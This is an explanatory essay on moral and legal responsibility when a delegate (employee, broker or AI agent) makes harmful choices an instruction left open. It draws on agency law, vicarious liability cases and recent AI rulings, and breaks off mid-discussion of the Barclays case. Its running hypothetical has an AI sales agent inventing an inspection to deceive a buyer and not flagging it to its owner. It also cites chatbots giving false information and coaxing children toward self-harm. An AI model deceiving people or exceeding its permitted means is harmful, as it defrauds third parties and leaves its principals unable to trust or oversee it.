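# When a delegate's discretion shifts responsibility away from the person who instructed it

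## What it means to instruct someone and leave them a choice

Delegation means having someone else do a task on one's behalf. An instruction rarely settles every detail, so the person carrying it out has to make choices, and some of those choices cause harm that nobody asked for. Who is responsible for such harm is an old question in moral philosophy and in employment and commercial law. It has come up again because companies and private users now give open-ended tasks to AI systems that plan and act for them.

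Suppose the owner of a shop that is closing down has 200 electric heaters left and tells a delegate, "Sell my stock by Friday at the best price you can get." On Thursday a buyer asks whether anyone has inspected the heaters. The delegate replies that an inspector passed them all last month. No inspector has seen them, but the buyer believes the delegate and pays $20,000 for goods worth perhaps half that. The owner did not ask for the lie, did not forbid it and did not know about it.

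The delegate could be an employee of the shop, an outside broker who sells for many clients and works in his own way, or an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and uses tools (here, email and an online marketplace) to pursue a goal. Philosophers dispute whether software can lie in the full sense, with an intention to deceive, but the buyer reads the same false sentence whether or not it can.

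In every version the owner is the principal, the person or organisation that gives the instruction and for whom the delegate does the task. The delegate is whoever or whatever carries out the task. The AI version also has a developer, the company that trained the model or built the AI agent, and a deployer. The deployer is the business that uses the agent or offers it to others, such as a marketplace that lets shop owners hand their selling over to software. An owner who installs an AI agent in the shop's own systems is both deployer and principal.

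The word "agent" can cause confusion here because it already has a legal meaning. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts widely consult, agency arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) treats loyalty, control and representation as essential to agency. Control includes the right to give new instructions partway through. DeMott's example is a 2013 case in which the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure were not the state's agents, partly because they answered to no one about what to argue in court. The employee in the stock sale is a legal agent and the broker may well be one, but on the prevailing view the AI agent is not. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that the *Restatement*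 classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, though only "at present", and a number of scholars reject even that classification.

### Four choices an instruction can leave open

A principal can rarely avoid the problem by giving complete instructions, because nobody can foresee every circumstance the delegate will face (Sitkoff 2013). Some principals also leave gaps on purpose, because they hired someone who knows the trade better than they do. In Kolt's AI example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify which platform, which customers or what sort of marketing, and the agent has to decide some of this before it can do anything.

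Discretion consists of the choices an instruction leaves to the delegate, and the stock sale involves four kinds. Discretion over means covers how to reach the result, including whether to advertise, phone people in the trade or hold an auction. It also covers what to tell a hesitant buyer, so the lie is a choice of means. Discretion over limits covers what the delegate may spend, risk or do to other people. The owner set no minimum price and never said "be honest", probably because honesty seemed too obvious to mention.

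A delegate may also have discretion over when to ask. A delegate who did not know whether the heaters had passed an inspection could have phoned the owner, but first decided to answer without checking, and then decided what to answer. Finally, the delegate may have discretion over the goal itself. "Best price" could mean the most money this week, or the most money from buyers who will not complain next month. If no decent offer arrives by Friday, someone has to decide whether the deadline or the price matters more. A delegate who concludes that the owner cares only about getting cash by Friday has made a decision about the goal, and will then find it easier to tell the lie.

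AI companies have begun to write rules for the same four choices. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, calls for a "scope of autonomy" that the AI system and its user both understand. The scope sets which sub-goals the system may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (money spent, data accessed) and when it must stop for approval, and it can list the tools allowed. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour time limit for the user to confirm before it books anything. The document forbids deception unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises it, so an instruction that does not mention lying would not permit the lie to the buyer. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document. It also warns against asking too often, since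 users who must confirm trivial steps start confirming everything out of habit.

Common law reaches a similar result by interpreting the instruction. Under the *Restatement*, a delegate may do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, and must reasonably infer what the principal wants. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching texts, gives the example of a mechanic told to repair a car's brakes. The instruction clearly covers turning a half-inch socket and clearly doesn't cover opening a laboratory to invent new brakes, while ordering parts falls somewhere in between.

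A delegate can therefore do more than the instruction permits. The employee had every opportunity to lie about the inspection, though the instruction, on any ordinary reading, didn't permit it. The limits of permission can blur, and an owner who adds "and I don't want to know how" has changed them. Most of the disagreement about responsibility concerns harm done when delegates do what they were able but not permitted to do. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* holds that delegation redistributes responsibility and does not remove it, which sounds right but leaves open how much each party bears.

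### Blame and liability

"Responsible" has at least two meanings here. A person is morally responsible for what happened if they are open to blame or praise for it, or have to answer for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay damages or suffer a penalty, and a person can have it without deserving blame.

Liability rests on different grounds. Fault-based liability requires that the person who pays did something wrong. The employee who lied on purpose plainly did, and the owner may have too. The *Restatement*, as Kolt reports, makes a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the delegate. An owner who hired a salesman with two fraud convictions and never looked at his emails would be liable for that negligence. The principal is also liable for wrongful conduct that falls within the delegate's actual authority, or that the principal ratifies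 afterwards, for example by learning of the lie and adopting the sale anyway.

Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to that person. The standard example is an employer, who is liable for the civil wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An employer who hired carefully and supervised well may still have to compensate the person harmed.

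Strict liability applies even where everyone took reasonable care. If a defective heater burns down the buyer's house, the manufacturer may owe damages even if it was careful. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues point to the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive as a recent model, because it combines strict liability for defects with presumptions that help claimants who cannot inspect how the product works.

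Vicarious liability, unlike strict liability, requires a wrongdoer. No court can find an AI agent guilty of fraud, so holding its owner vicariously liable lacks its usual basis. Cheong and colleagues add that the scope-of-employment test is hard to apply to AI agents in practice, because courts rely partly on factors such as an employee's drunkenness or personal motives, which AI agents don't have.

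The question of who is responsible for an event can therefore have several correct answers. Blame depends on what a person knew, intended and could have done. Damages serve other purposes, and Kolt names compensating the injured and giving those in charge a reason to take care. In the employee version, the employee deserves the blame and the owner perhaps none, yet the owner pays because the employee does not have $10,000. The employee is also liable, since legal agents are personally liable for their own wrongs even when acting within their authority. With the broker, the owner may not be vicariously liable under the control test, which depends on whether the owner had the right to direct how the work was done or only what result was wanted. Yet the lie is the same, and the owner is no better or worse a person. With the AI agent, the party who drew most of the blame in the first version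 is no longer there to blame or sue.

The owner can also be wholly to blame for careless hiring while the salesman is wholly to blame for lying. Neither's blame reduces the other's, but the buyer can recover the lost money only once.

### How much the user of an AI agent still decides

Many arrangements lie between an owner using software to do something and the software doing it alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the role that remains for the user, meaning whoever issues the initial request.

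| Level and user's role | What the user still decides | The stock sale at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The whole plan, and every action: the agent acts only on request or after approval | The owner picks the buyers and asks the agent to draft each message |
| 2. Collaborator | A share of the plan and the work; the user can edit anything and take over at any time | The owner negotiates with large buyers while the agent handles small ones in a shared file |
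| 3. Consultant | Preferences and general direction; the user can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over | The agent runs the sale and asks the owner whether speed or price matters more |
| 4. Approver | Yes or no on actions marked as consequential, and help when the agent is stuck | The agent negotiates alone and asks the owner to confirm the $20,000 sale |
| 5. Observer | Only whether to press the emergency off-switch | The owner can read the log while the agent sells the heaters |

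The level of autonomy is a design decision and does not follow from how capable the system is. Feng and colleagues describe the same imaginary agent, with the same model and tools, at all five levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, also covers one by Morris and colleagues in which, by contrast, autonomy rises as AI systems become more general. Treating the level as a design decision is more useful for questions of responsibility, because it directs attention to a choice that somebody made.

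The scale measures involvement, not blame. Feng and colleagues write that more "responsibility" shifts onto the agent at level 3, but they mean responsibility for planning. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for risk management and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones, but these are precautions and don't assign blame either. The levels track who plans and when the agent has to ask, but show little about the limits on what it can do. A level 5 agent that can send only fixed price quotes has far less room to deceive a buyer than a level 4 agent that can write whatever it likes in its emails.

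At Level 4, an owner's involvement can be a poor guide to how much blame they deserve. The owner confirms a sale at $20,000 and has, in some sense, approved it. But the message about the inspector went out earlier, and the agent never flagged it. Feng and colleagues' open questions include the risks that an agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential and that users who have stopped paying attention may approve whatever appears. An owner who was shown the message and clicked without reading it is in a worse moral position than one who never had the chance to see it, although both count as approvers.

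### The party behind the delegate

The developer sets an AI agent's level of autonomy, or at least the range of levels on offer, so the owner's absence from a decision may not be the owner's doing. Ordinary delegation has no such third party. When an owner instructs an employee, only two people are involved, and the employee's reasoning is the employee's own. As Cheong and colleagues describe it, an AI agent's behavior is shaped before the owner gives any instruction by the company that trained the model, the host that runs it and the business that added tools and instructions. They write that the provider "constitutes the agent's reasoning".

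Parents, schools and former employers also shape human delegates, but they are gone by the time of the sale, and the salesman can disregard what they taught him. A developer's influence continues through the task itself. OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command, with its own rules at the top, those of the "developer" next and the user's below them. (OpenAI uses "developer" for a business that builds on its models, which in the stock sale would usually be the deployer.) Users may never see the higher-ranking instructions. The owner's sentence about the heaters therefore comes last and has less authority than everything except OpenAI's own overridable defaults.

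The false statement could then have come from several places. The words "best price you can get" may have led the agent to make it. The marketplace that deployed the agent may have added a hidden instruction to close every sale, or the developer's training may have rewarded replies that satisfy the person asking, whether or not they are true. Outsiders will struggle to identify the cause. Cheong and colleagues observe that, without internal logs, the same harmful output could reflect too little testing, a risk taken knowingly or a deliberate trade-off.

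It can be hard to say even whose delegate the software is. An earlier draft of *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a traveller who asks an airline's AI agent to book a cheap flight. Although the traveller makes the request, the agent acts for the airline, and the traveller is at best an outsider it deals with. The question gets harder when one AI agent passes part of its task to another. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the first agent becomes the second agent's user, but the shop owner is still the principal both work for.

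### Who answers for the lie

One answer is that the owner is responsible, having started the sale and stood to gain from it. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law exists partly to stop principals from escaping the consequences of acting through others. Another answer is that responsibility falls on whoever controlled the means, which would be the owner if the delegate is a closely directed employee, the broker if the owner bought only a result, and possibly the developer if the delegate is an AI agent. Others hold the delegate responsible, arguing that a free choice to deceive is an intervening act, so the harm can't be traced back to the instruction. Some philosophers think that no one may be responsible for what an AI agent chose, because none of the people involved had the knowledge or control that blame requires. They call this a responsibility gap. The last answer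 is that each party is responsible for its own failure: the owner for a careless instruction, the deployer for a reckless set-up, the developer for a model prone to deceive, and a human delegate for the lie.

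## The view that whoever gives the instruction answers for the delegate's choices

On this view, the shop owner answers for the lie about the heaters, though the owner never asked for it. The owner left the method open because that was easier than handling the sale or writing a script, and got the delegate's judgment as part of the arrangement. If that judgment had led to an honest sale at $20,000, the owner would have kept the money without asking whose idea it was. It is hard to see why the owner should be able to disown that judgment when it leads to fraud.

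A rule that released principals who left the means open would also encourage them to give vague instructions. An owner who wrote out careful instructions would carry more liability than one who said "best price you can get, and I don't want to know how".

An old legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, expresses this view. It means that whoever acts through another acts themselves. This is close to literally true when the principal ordered the act, but it is a fiction when the delegate does something the principal would have forbidden. Courts have spent about two centuries working out how far to apply that fiction, mostly in cases about employers.

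### How an employer comes to pay for an employee's lie

Section 2.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* contains the rule on employers' vicarious liability. Suppose the delegate in the stock sale is an employee and the buyer sues the shop.

The buyer first has to show an employment relationship. Under section 7.07, a legal agent is an employee if the principal directs the "manner and means" of the work or has the right to do so. An owner with that right is an employer even if he leaves the salesman alone all week, and even if the salesman is unpaid. An outside broker usually isn't an employee, because of the independent contractor rule.

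Next, the buyer has to show that the employee committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as fraud or negligence. Fraud requires, roughly, a false statement of fact, made to get the buyer to rely on it by someone who knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true. The buyer must also rely on the statement and lose something as a result. The salesman who invented the inspector meets all of these requirements. A salesman who misread an old certificate in good faith has not committed fraud, though he may have been negligent. If he committed no tort, the shop owes nothing under this rule.

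The last question is whether the salesman acted within the scope of his employment. Employees do so when they perform assigned work or do something else that is subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they don't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Answering a buyer's question about the stock is assigned work, and the salesman lied to close the owner's sale. He may also have wanted a commission, but a mixed motive doesn't take him outside the scope of employment.

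This test does not depend on whether the owner authorised the lie or how much choice the owner left the delegate. Even an express ban may make no difference. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival bus, despite the company's written orders not to race or obstruct rivals. The company had to pay for the damage because he was doing the job it had hired him to do, even though he did it in a way it had forbidden.

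Some US courts still use an older, longer test from the 1958 edition of the *Restatement*. The legal handbook *Employer-Employee Law* (2008) lists the test's conditions in *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency*: the employee was hired to do that kind of thing, did it roughly within the authorised time and place, and did it at least partly to serve the employer. If the employee used force on purpose, the employer must also have had some reason to expect it. According to the handbook's chapter on the 2006 edition, that edition merged several overlapping sections into the simpler question. In *Trump v. Carroll* (2023), the District of Columbia's highest court confirmed that it generally follows the older test. It declined to decide whether Donald Trump had acted within the scope of his employment as president, because the answer depended on the facts.

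### Where employer liability stops

In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a man crossing Bishopsgate Street in London. The master argued that the cart never had any business in that part of town. Baron Parke, the judge, told the jury that a master pays when a servant goes out of his way while on the master's business, even against implied orders, but not when the servant is on "a frolic of his own". The jury awarded the injured man £30. Lawyers still call a small departure from the job a detour and abandoning it a frolic. A salesman who stops for lunch on his way to a buyer is on a detour, but if he takes the shop's van to the coast for the weekend, he is on a frolic.

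Under the frolic rule, an employer's liability depends on what the employee was trying to do. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a federal appeals court in New York instead considered what risks the enterprise brings with it. A Coast Guard ship lay in a floating drydock in Brooklyn when one of its sailors came back drunk from shore leave. For no known reason, he turned wheels on the drydock wall that let water into the tanks on one side. The ship slid off its blocks and the drydock partly sank. The government had to pay, even though the sailor was serving no purpose of the Coast Guard's. Judge Friendly reasoned that an enterprise can't fairly disclaim accidents that are characteristic of its activities, and that sailors returning through the drydock after drinking ashore are a characteristic risk of keeping a ship there. The government would not have been liable if the sailor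 had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer was not liable for an employee's data leak. Andrew Skelton, a senior auditor at the British supermarket chain, held a grudge over a disciplinary warning. The company gave him payroll data for its whole workforce to pass to its outside auditors, which he did. He also kept a copy, and later put the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The lower courts had held the company liable, reasoning that the leak grew out of a task it had given him. Lord Reed accepted that the job had given Skelton the opportunity to leak the data, but held that opportunity was not enough. Skelton was pursuing a vendetta against his employer, and publishing the data was not something it had engaged him to do.

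These cases show that the amount of discretion is a poor guide to who is liable. The bus driver in *Limpus* had orders against exactly what he did, and the sailor had no discretion over the drydock, yet both employers were liable. Skelton's employer trusted him with everyone's bank details but was not liable. The courts looked instead at the employee's purpose, or at how closely the wrong was connected with the work. The lie about the heaters meets both tests, but the courts disagree about which counts for more. Under the *Restatement*'s purpose test, the sailor's employer would not be liable.

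The frolic exception, which releases the principal when a delegate acts for its own purposes, fits AI agents poorly because they have no personal grudges or time off. Harm an AI agent does during a task will nearly always look like part of the task, so the exception, applied literally, would almost never release the principal.

### Why the employer and not someone else

In *Various Claimants v Catholic Child Welfare Society* (2012), a UK Supreme Court case about abuse by members of a Catholic teaching order, Lord Phillips collected the usual reasons for holding an employer liable for an employee's wrongs. The employer is more likely than the employee to have money or insurance. The employee was acting on the employer's behalf and as part of its business, so the employer stood to gain. The employer also created the risk by giving the employee the job, and had some control over what the employee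 did.

The arguments from benefit and risk creation are at least as strong when the principal leaves more to the delegate's discretion. An owner who lets a salesman decide what to tell nervous buyers creates more risk of a lie than one who gives him a script. Discretion could weaken the argument from control. Lord Phillips answered that many employees have skills nobody else in the company could direct, so control today means being able to direct what the employee does, not how. The *Restatement* still refers to control over the manner and means of the work, though the right to control them is enough even if the employer never uses it.

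The employer also chose the employee. An employer who chose carelessly is already liable for that negligence, so vicarious liability matters most where the employer was careful or the victim can't prove carelessness.

Ability to pay is the weakest of the reasons for holding an employer liable, since it would apply equally to any rich stranger. Lord Reed made this point in *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), adding that employers insure themselves because they are liable, not the other way round.

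None of these reasons shows that the employer deserves blame. The view that whoever gives the instruction answers for the result is much more convincing about who should pay than about who did wrong.

### Sales the owner never approved

The buyer of the heaters may not need tort law. A factual statement about goods can become a promise in the contract of sale, and a buyer who relied on an important false statement can usually cancel the sale, even if the seller believed the statement. Whether the salesman's statements bind the owner depends on the salesman's authority, meaning the power to act with legal effect for someone else.

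A delegate has actual authority to do something when the delegate reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. Discretion widens that authority. A salesman told "Best price you can get" can reasonably believe that he may give discounts, hold an auction or offer free delivery, but not that the owner wants him to invent an inspector.

Apparent authority depends on the buyer's reasonable belief, which must be traceable to something the principal did, such as putting the salesman behind the counter. If the owner has privately told the salesman never to sell a heater for less than $80, and a buyer unaware of this pays $60, the sale stands. The owner can complain to the salesman, who had a duty to stay within his actual authority. The owner can't escape the sale by staying hidden from the buyer, because the American Law Institute's text bars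 an undisclosed principal from relying on private limits that a buyer would not have expected.

Apparent authority can also make a principal liable for a fraud that served only the delegate. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), the managing clerk of a firm of solicitors tricked a widow into signing her cottages over to him. Because the firm gained nothing, it might have escaped liability under the purpose test alone. The House of Lords held the firm liable because it had put the clerk in a position to deal with clients on its behalf.

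These rules apply fairly easily to software, since they depend on what the principal communicated and what the buyer could reasonably believe. Some businesses already act as if the rules covered their software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a chief executive who used AI tools to sell online and handle customer service, and who honoured the prices the software quoted even when they were wrong.

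### Treating software as a tool

The *Restatement*'s official comments classify computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user faces the same consequences as if any other instrument had malfunctioned. On this approach, the AI agent in the stock sale has no legal discretion, because the law recognises nobody between the owner and the buyer who could exercise it. The law therefore attributes the false sentence to the owner, as it would if the sentence had come from a faulty sign in the window.

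Desai and Riedl agree that AI agents are fundamentally software. They would use agency law to identify problems that designers should guard against, such as unclear authority and conflicts of interest, rather than apply it to AI agents directly. They argue that technical limits on what an agent can do may work better than incentives and penalties meant for people.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has put the tool view bluntly. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing AI agents as if they "break loose" and have desires of their own. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." Ferguson said that where companies had announced their systems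 had escaped control, the audit trails showed that somebody had instructed the systems to do what they did.

These were conference remarks, not a rule. They are consistent with Ferguson's earlier position, which Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, traces to a 2024 case about Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr's maker for what customers might do with it, and as chair later had the order withdrawn. It is less clear who was using the tool in the recent incidents. According to Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Reuters took the remarks to be aimed at developers that instruct agents. Hennis reads the logic as applying to whoever gave the instruction, which inside a company may be its own sales team.

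The hammer comparison works best when the instruction itself asks for the harmful act. Ferguson illustrated it with an online joke in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is then horrified to learn that it has. In the stock sale, nobody told the AI agent to lie. An audit trail would show the instruction "Sell my stock by Friday at the best price you can get" and, some hours later, a message about an inspector. The dispute would be about what the agent did between the two.

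Treating the AI agent as a tool rather than an employee can also leave the buyer worse off. An employer is liable for an employee's fraud however careful the employer was, but someone whose hammer flies apart and injures a bystander is usually liable only if they were careless, for example by using a hammer they knew was loose. So if the agent's owner had no reason to expect it to lie, the buyer can cancel the sale under the tool view but may not get damages in tort.

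### A wrong that nobody intended

Fraud requires that someone knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was. The owner didn't know about the statement, and a tool can't know anything. US hacking law has the same difficulty. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who accepts that AI agents' actions are not independent of their creators but warns that the main federal statute covers only people who access a computer intentionally.

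Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose a way round this in a 2026 white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics. They call AI agents "phantom agents" because their actions affect people's legal rights but they can't be held responsible themselves. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) set out the argument in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*. Courts can't observe intention directly, so they infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They could therefore treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without deciding that the software has a mind or is a legal person, and then attribute that conduct to people or organisations.

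Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to do this:

- how far the system went beyond what a human directed;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal past obstacles;
- whether its designers built it to win trust or emotional attachment;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct;
- where it operates, including whether the setting is high-risk or the users are vulnerable.

In the stock sale, the lie went well beyond the owner's words and overcame a buyer's hesitation, so a court using these factors might well treat it as intentional. The gap between instruction and act, which the owner would like to use as an excuse, counts in favour of finding intention. That finding would give the buyer a fraud to sue over and supply the wrongdoing that vicarious liability lacks when the delegate is software. However, the factors are a proposal that no court has adopted as a test. They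 also don't settle who committed the fraud, and Gervais and Nay's candidates include the developer, the deployer, the company that integrated the system and the user.

### Two companies that could not blame their software

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, published on another page of the site, didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within the week and tried for months to get the reduction refunded, without success.

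In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages.

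The Air Canada chatbot case is small but often cited. Air Canada sent an employee to argue it, gave no information about how the chatbot worked and never explained its argument. The tribunal also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so Air Canada lost through its own negligence. The decision leaves open whether a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have had to pay.

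A regional court in Munich went further in LG München I (2026), holding Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The overviews had wrongly linked two German publishing companies to subscription scams. On 28 May 2026 the court issued a preliminary injunction against Google, backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts had long treated a search engine as only indirectly responsible for other people's pages, and liable only after someone had notified it of an obvious infringement. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the Munich court held Google directly liable because an overview composes new statements, some of which appear in none of the pages it cites.

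The court held that Google could not rely on users to check the answer against the links. It also denied Google the protection that courts had given search engines because the internet would be unusable without them. The court reasoned that the overviews are not indispensable, since people can find their way around with links alone. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds that treating the overviews like ordinary search results would, in the court's view, leave people harmed by invented claims with no legal remedy. Google announced an appeal, according to Security Management. Vetrugno cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that support a similar conclusion under different statutes, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may take up the question on appeal from Hamm.

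The tribunal and the court each held the company that deployed the software responsible for what the software told people. Neither decision supports the view that whoever gives the instruction answers, if that means the person who typed the request. Moffatt typed the question to the chatbot, and a member of the public typed the search. Google had also built its system, so the Munich case can't settle whether a deployer should answer for a model that somebody else trained.

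### What California's law rules out

California has written part of the view into statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which Assembly Bill 316 added with effect from 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system blamed for a harm from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had chatbots in mind more than sales agents. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she refers to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

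The statute preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and lets a defendant bring "other evidence relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity". Lee and colleagues call the statute narrow and note that it doesn't create strict liability. A buyer who sues the shop in California still has to prove a tort. The shop's owner can argue that the marketplace configured the AI agent badly, or that the developer trained it badly, and a court can divide the fault between them.

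The owner can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the lie, so the statute may achieve less than it seems to. It bars the defence that the AI did it on its own, but in many cases the same evidence will support the separate defence that no one could have predicted that the AI would do it. The statute also does not settle whether the developer, the deployer or the user is responsible.

### Whether a consumer is like an employer

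California's word "used" covers a private person with an AI agent on their phone as well as an airline. Critics of the employer comparison object that very little of what makes employer liability fair applies to such a person. An employer interviews candidates, trains them, watches them work and can tell them to do the job differently. A consumer picks one of a few products, can't inspect how it was trained and may never see the instructions that take priority over their own. Ability to pay, one of the reasons Lord Phillips listed, mostly doesn't apply either, since few households carry insurance against false statements by their software.

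One reply is that employers often lack close control too. A hospital manager can't direct a surgeon's hands, but the hospital pays for the surgeon's negligence. Consumers also control whether they use an AI agent, what they ask of it, which accounts they connect and whether it can act without approval. Hennis gives the example of a sales team that gives an AI agent permission to change customer records and asks it to merge the duplicates. If the agent merges the records of two different customers, the team answers for having granted that access without a review step, even if the merging software was faulty. The same reasoning would apply to a private user who connects a bank account and switches off the confirmations.

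The reply is persuasive for businesses and for private users who had a real choice of settings. It is weaker where the product came with one mode and no warning. A hospital also has more control than a consumer, who can only switch the product off. It can dismiss a surgeon, retrain the rest and change its procedures, and it employs people to notice when something goes wrong.

Benefit is still a reason to hold the consumer responsible, but only up to a point. If a private seller's AI agent tells the lie about the inspection and collects $10,000 more than the goods are worth, the seller has no good claim to keep the money, however little control they had, and returning it costs them only what the lie brought in. But if the buyer relied on the lie, left the heaters running overnight and lost a warehouse, the loss would be many times the seller's gain, and the profit on the sale would not be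 enough reason to make the seller pay for it.

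## The view that control over the means decides: independent contractors and similar rules

An employer is liable for harm caused by an employee's choices partly because the employer could have directed those choices. But principals also hire people they have no right to direct, such as an electrician, a removal firm or an outside broker. Lawyers call these delegates independent contractors, and they are usually liable for the harm they cause instead of the principal. This is the main area of law in which leaving the means to someone else releases the principal from liability.

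The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the law of civil wrongs, states the rule in section 409. As the Iowa Supreme Court quotes it in *Van Fossen v. MidAmerican Energy Company*, whoever hires an independent contractor is not liable for "physical harm" that the contractor or the contractor's staff cause. The Ninth Circuit's *Independent Contractor*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, does not limit the rule to physical harm.

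In *Anderson v. Marathon Petroleum Company* (1986), Judge Posner explained the reason for the rule. An employee lets the employer direct the details of the work in exchange for a wage, while a contractor promises a result and the principal checks only that. The principal often hires a contractor because he doesn't understand the work, so he can't easily prevent the contractor's carelessness. *Van Fossen* adds that liable principals would have to learn their contractors' trades well enough to supervise them, and so pay twice for the same expertise.

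This reasoning works only if you can tell from the result whether the contractor did the work properly. A shop owner who looks only at the $20,000 will be pleased, and will learn about the invented inspector only if the buyer complains.

### Telling an employee from a contractor

Courts use the control test to separate employees from contractors. One widely used version is section 220 of the 1958 *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, which Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* reprints. Section 220 relies on the same right of control as the 2006 edition and lists ten of the facts for courts to consider.

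| Fact to consider | The shop's salesman | The outside broker |
|---|---|---|
| How much control over details the agreement gives the principal | The owner may dictate prices, hours and wording | The owner may set only the result |
| Whether the delegate has a distinct occupation or business | No | Yes, a brokerage |
| Whether people in the area usually do such work under direction or as unsupervised specialists | Under a shop manager | Unsupervised |
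| The skill required | Modest | Knowledge of the trade and its buyers |
| Who supplies the tools and the workplace | The shop | The broker |
| The length of the engagement | Three years so far | One week |
| Payment by time or by the job | Weekly wage | Commission on the sale |
| Whether the work is part of the principal's regular business | Yes | Yes, since a shop sells goods |
| What relationship the parties believe they are creating | Employment | A single engagement |
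| Whether the principal is in business | Yes | Yes |

The facts on the list have no fixed weights, and they can support different conclusions. Suppose the broker has worked for nobody else for three years, sits in the shop's back room, uses its phone and has to follow the owner's script. A court would probably treat him as an employee, even if his contract calls him independent and he is paid on commission. If the shop's salesman leaves, finds other clients and takes on the clearance sale for a fixed fee, he is now probably a contractor, though he sells the same heaters to the same people.

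The wording of the instruction makes little difference. The owner can give the salesman and the broker the same open instruction, leaving them the same choices. But the owner could have told the salesman on Thursday what to write to the buyer, and he had no right to do that to the broker. Under this rule, discretion releases the principal only if the principal has no right to override it, so an employee's discretion does not release the employer, who can withdraw it at any time.

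### Accidents and false statements

The broker's independence matters most for accidents. If he knocks down a cyclist while delivering the heaters, the cyclist has to sue the broker, but if the salesman does it, the cyclist can sue the shop as well.

The owner is more likely to be liable for the lie about the inspection, because the broker may have told it on the owner's behalf. An independent contractor "may or may not be an agent", according to the *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958), and a broker who negotiates in the owner's name usually is one. Section 257 makes a principal liable for an agent's wrongful false statements if the agent had actual or apparent authority to make them, whether or not the agent is an employee. Buyers expect a seller's broker to answer questions about the goods, so the owner may have to pay for the lie, though not for the cyclist.

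The owner is safer if the broker buys the heaters for $9,000 and resells them on his own account, because the broker is then not speaking for the owner when the buyer asks about the inspection.

A delegate's control over the means therefore does more to excuse the person who instructed it when the delegate causes a driving accident than when it lies to a customer. This matters for AI agents that work through email and online marketplaces, because the harm they do is more likely to resemble lying to a customer than causing an accident.

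### A bank and its doctor

In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the contractor rule still applied after a long expansion of vicarious liability. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020) sets out the facts. Barclays required job applicants to pass a medical examination, and between 1968 and about 1984 it sent some of them to Dr Bates, a self-employed doctor. He examined them without a chaperone in a consulting room at his home. After he died in 2009, 126 people sued the bank, alleging that he had sexually assaulted them.

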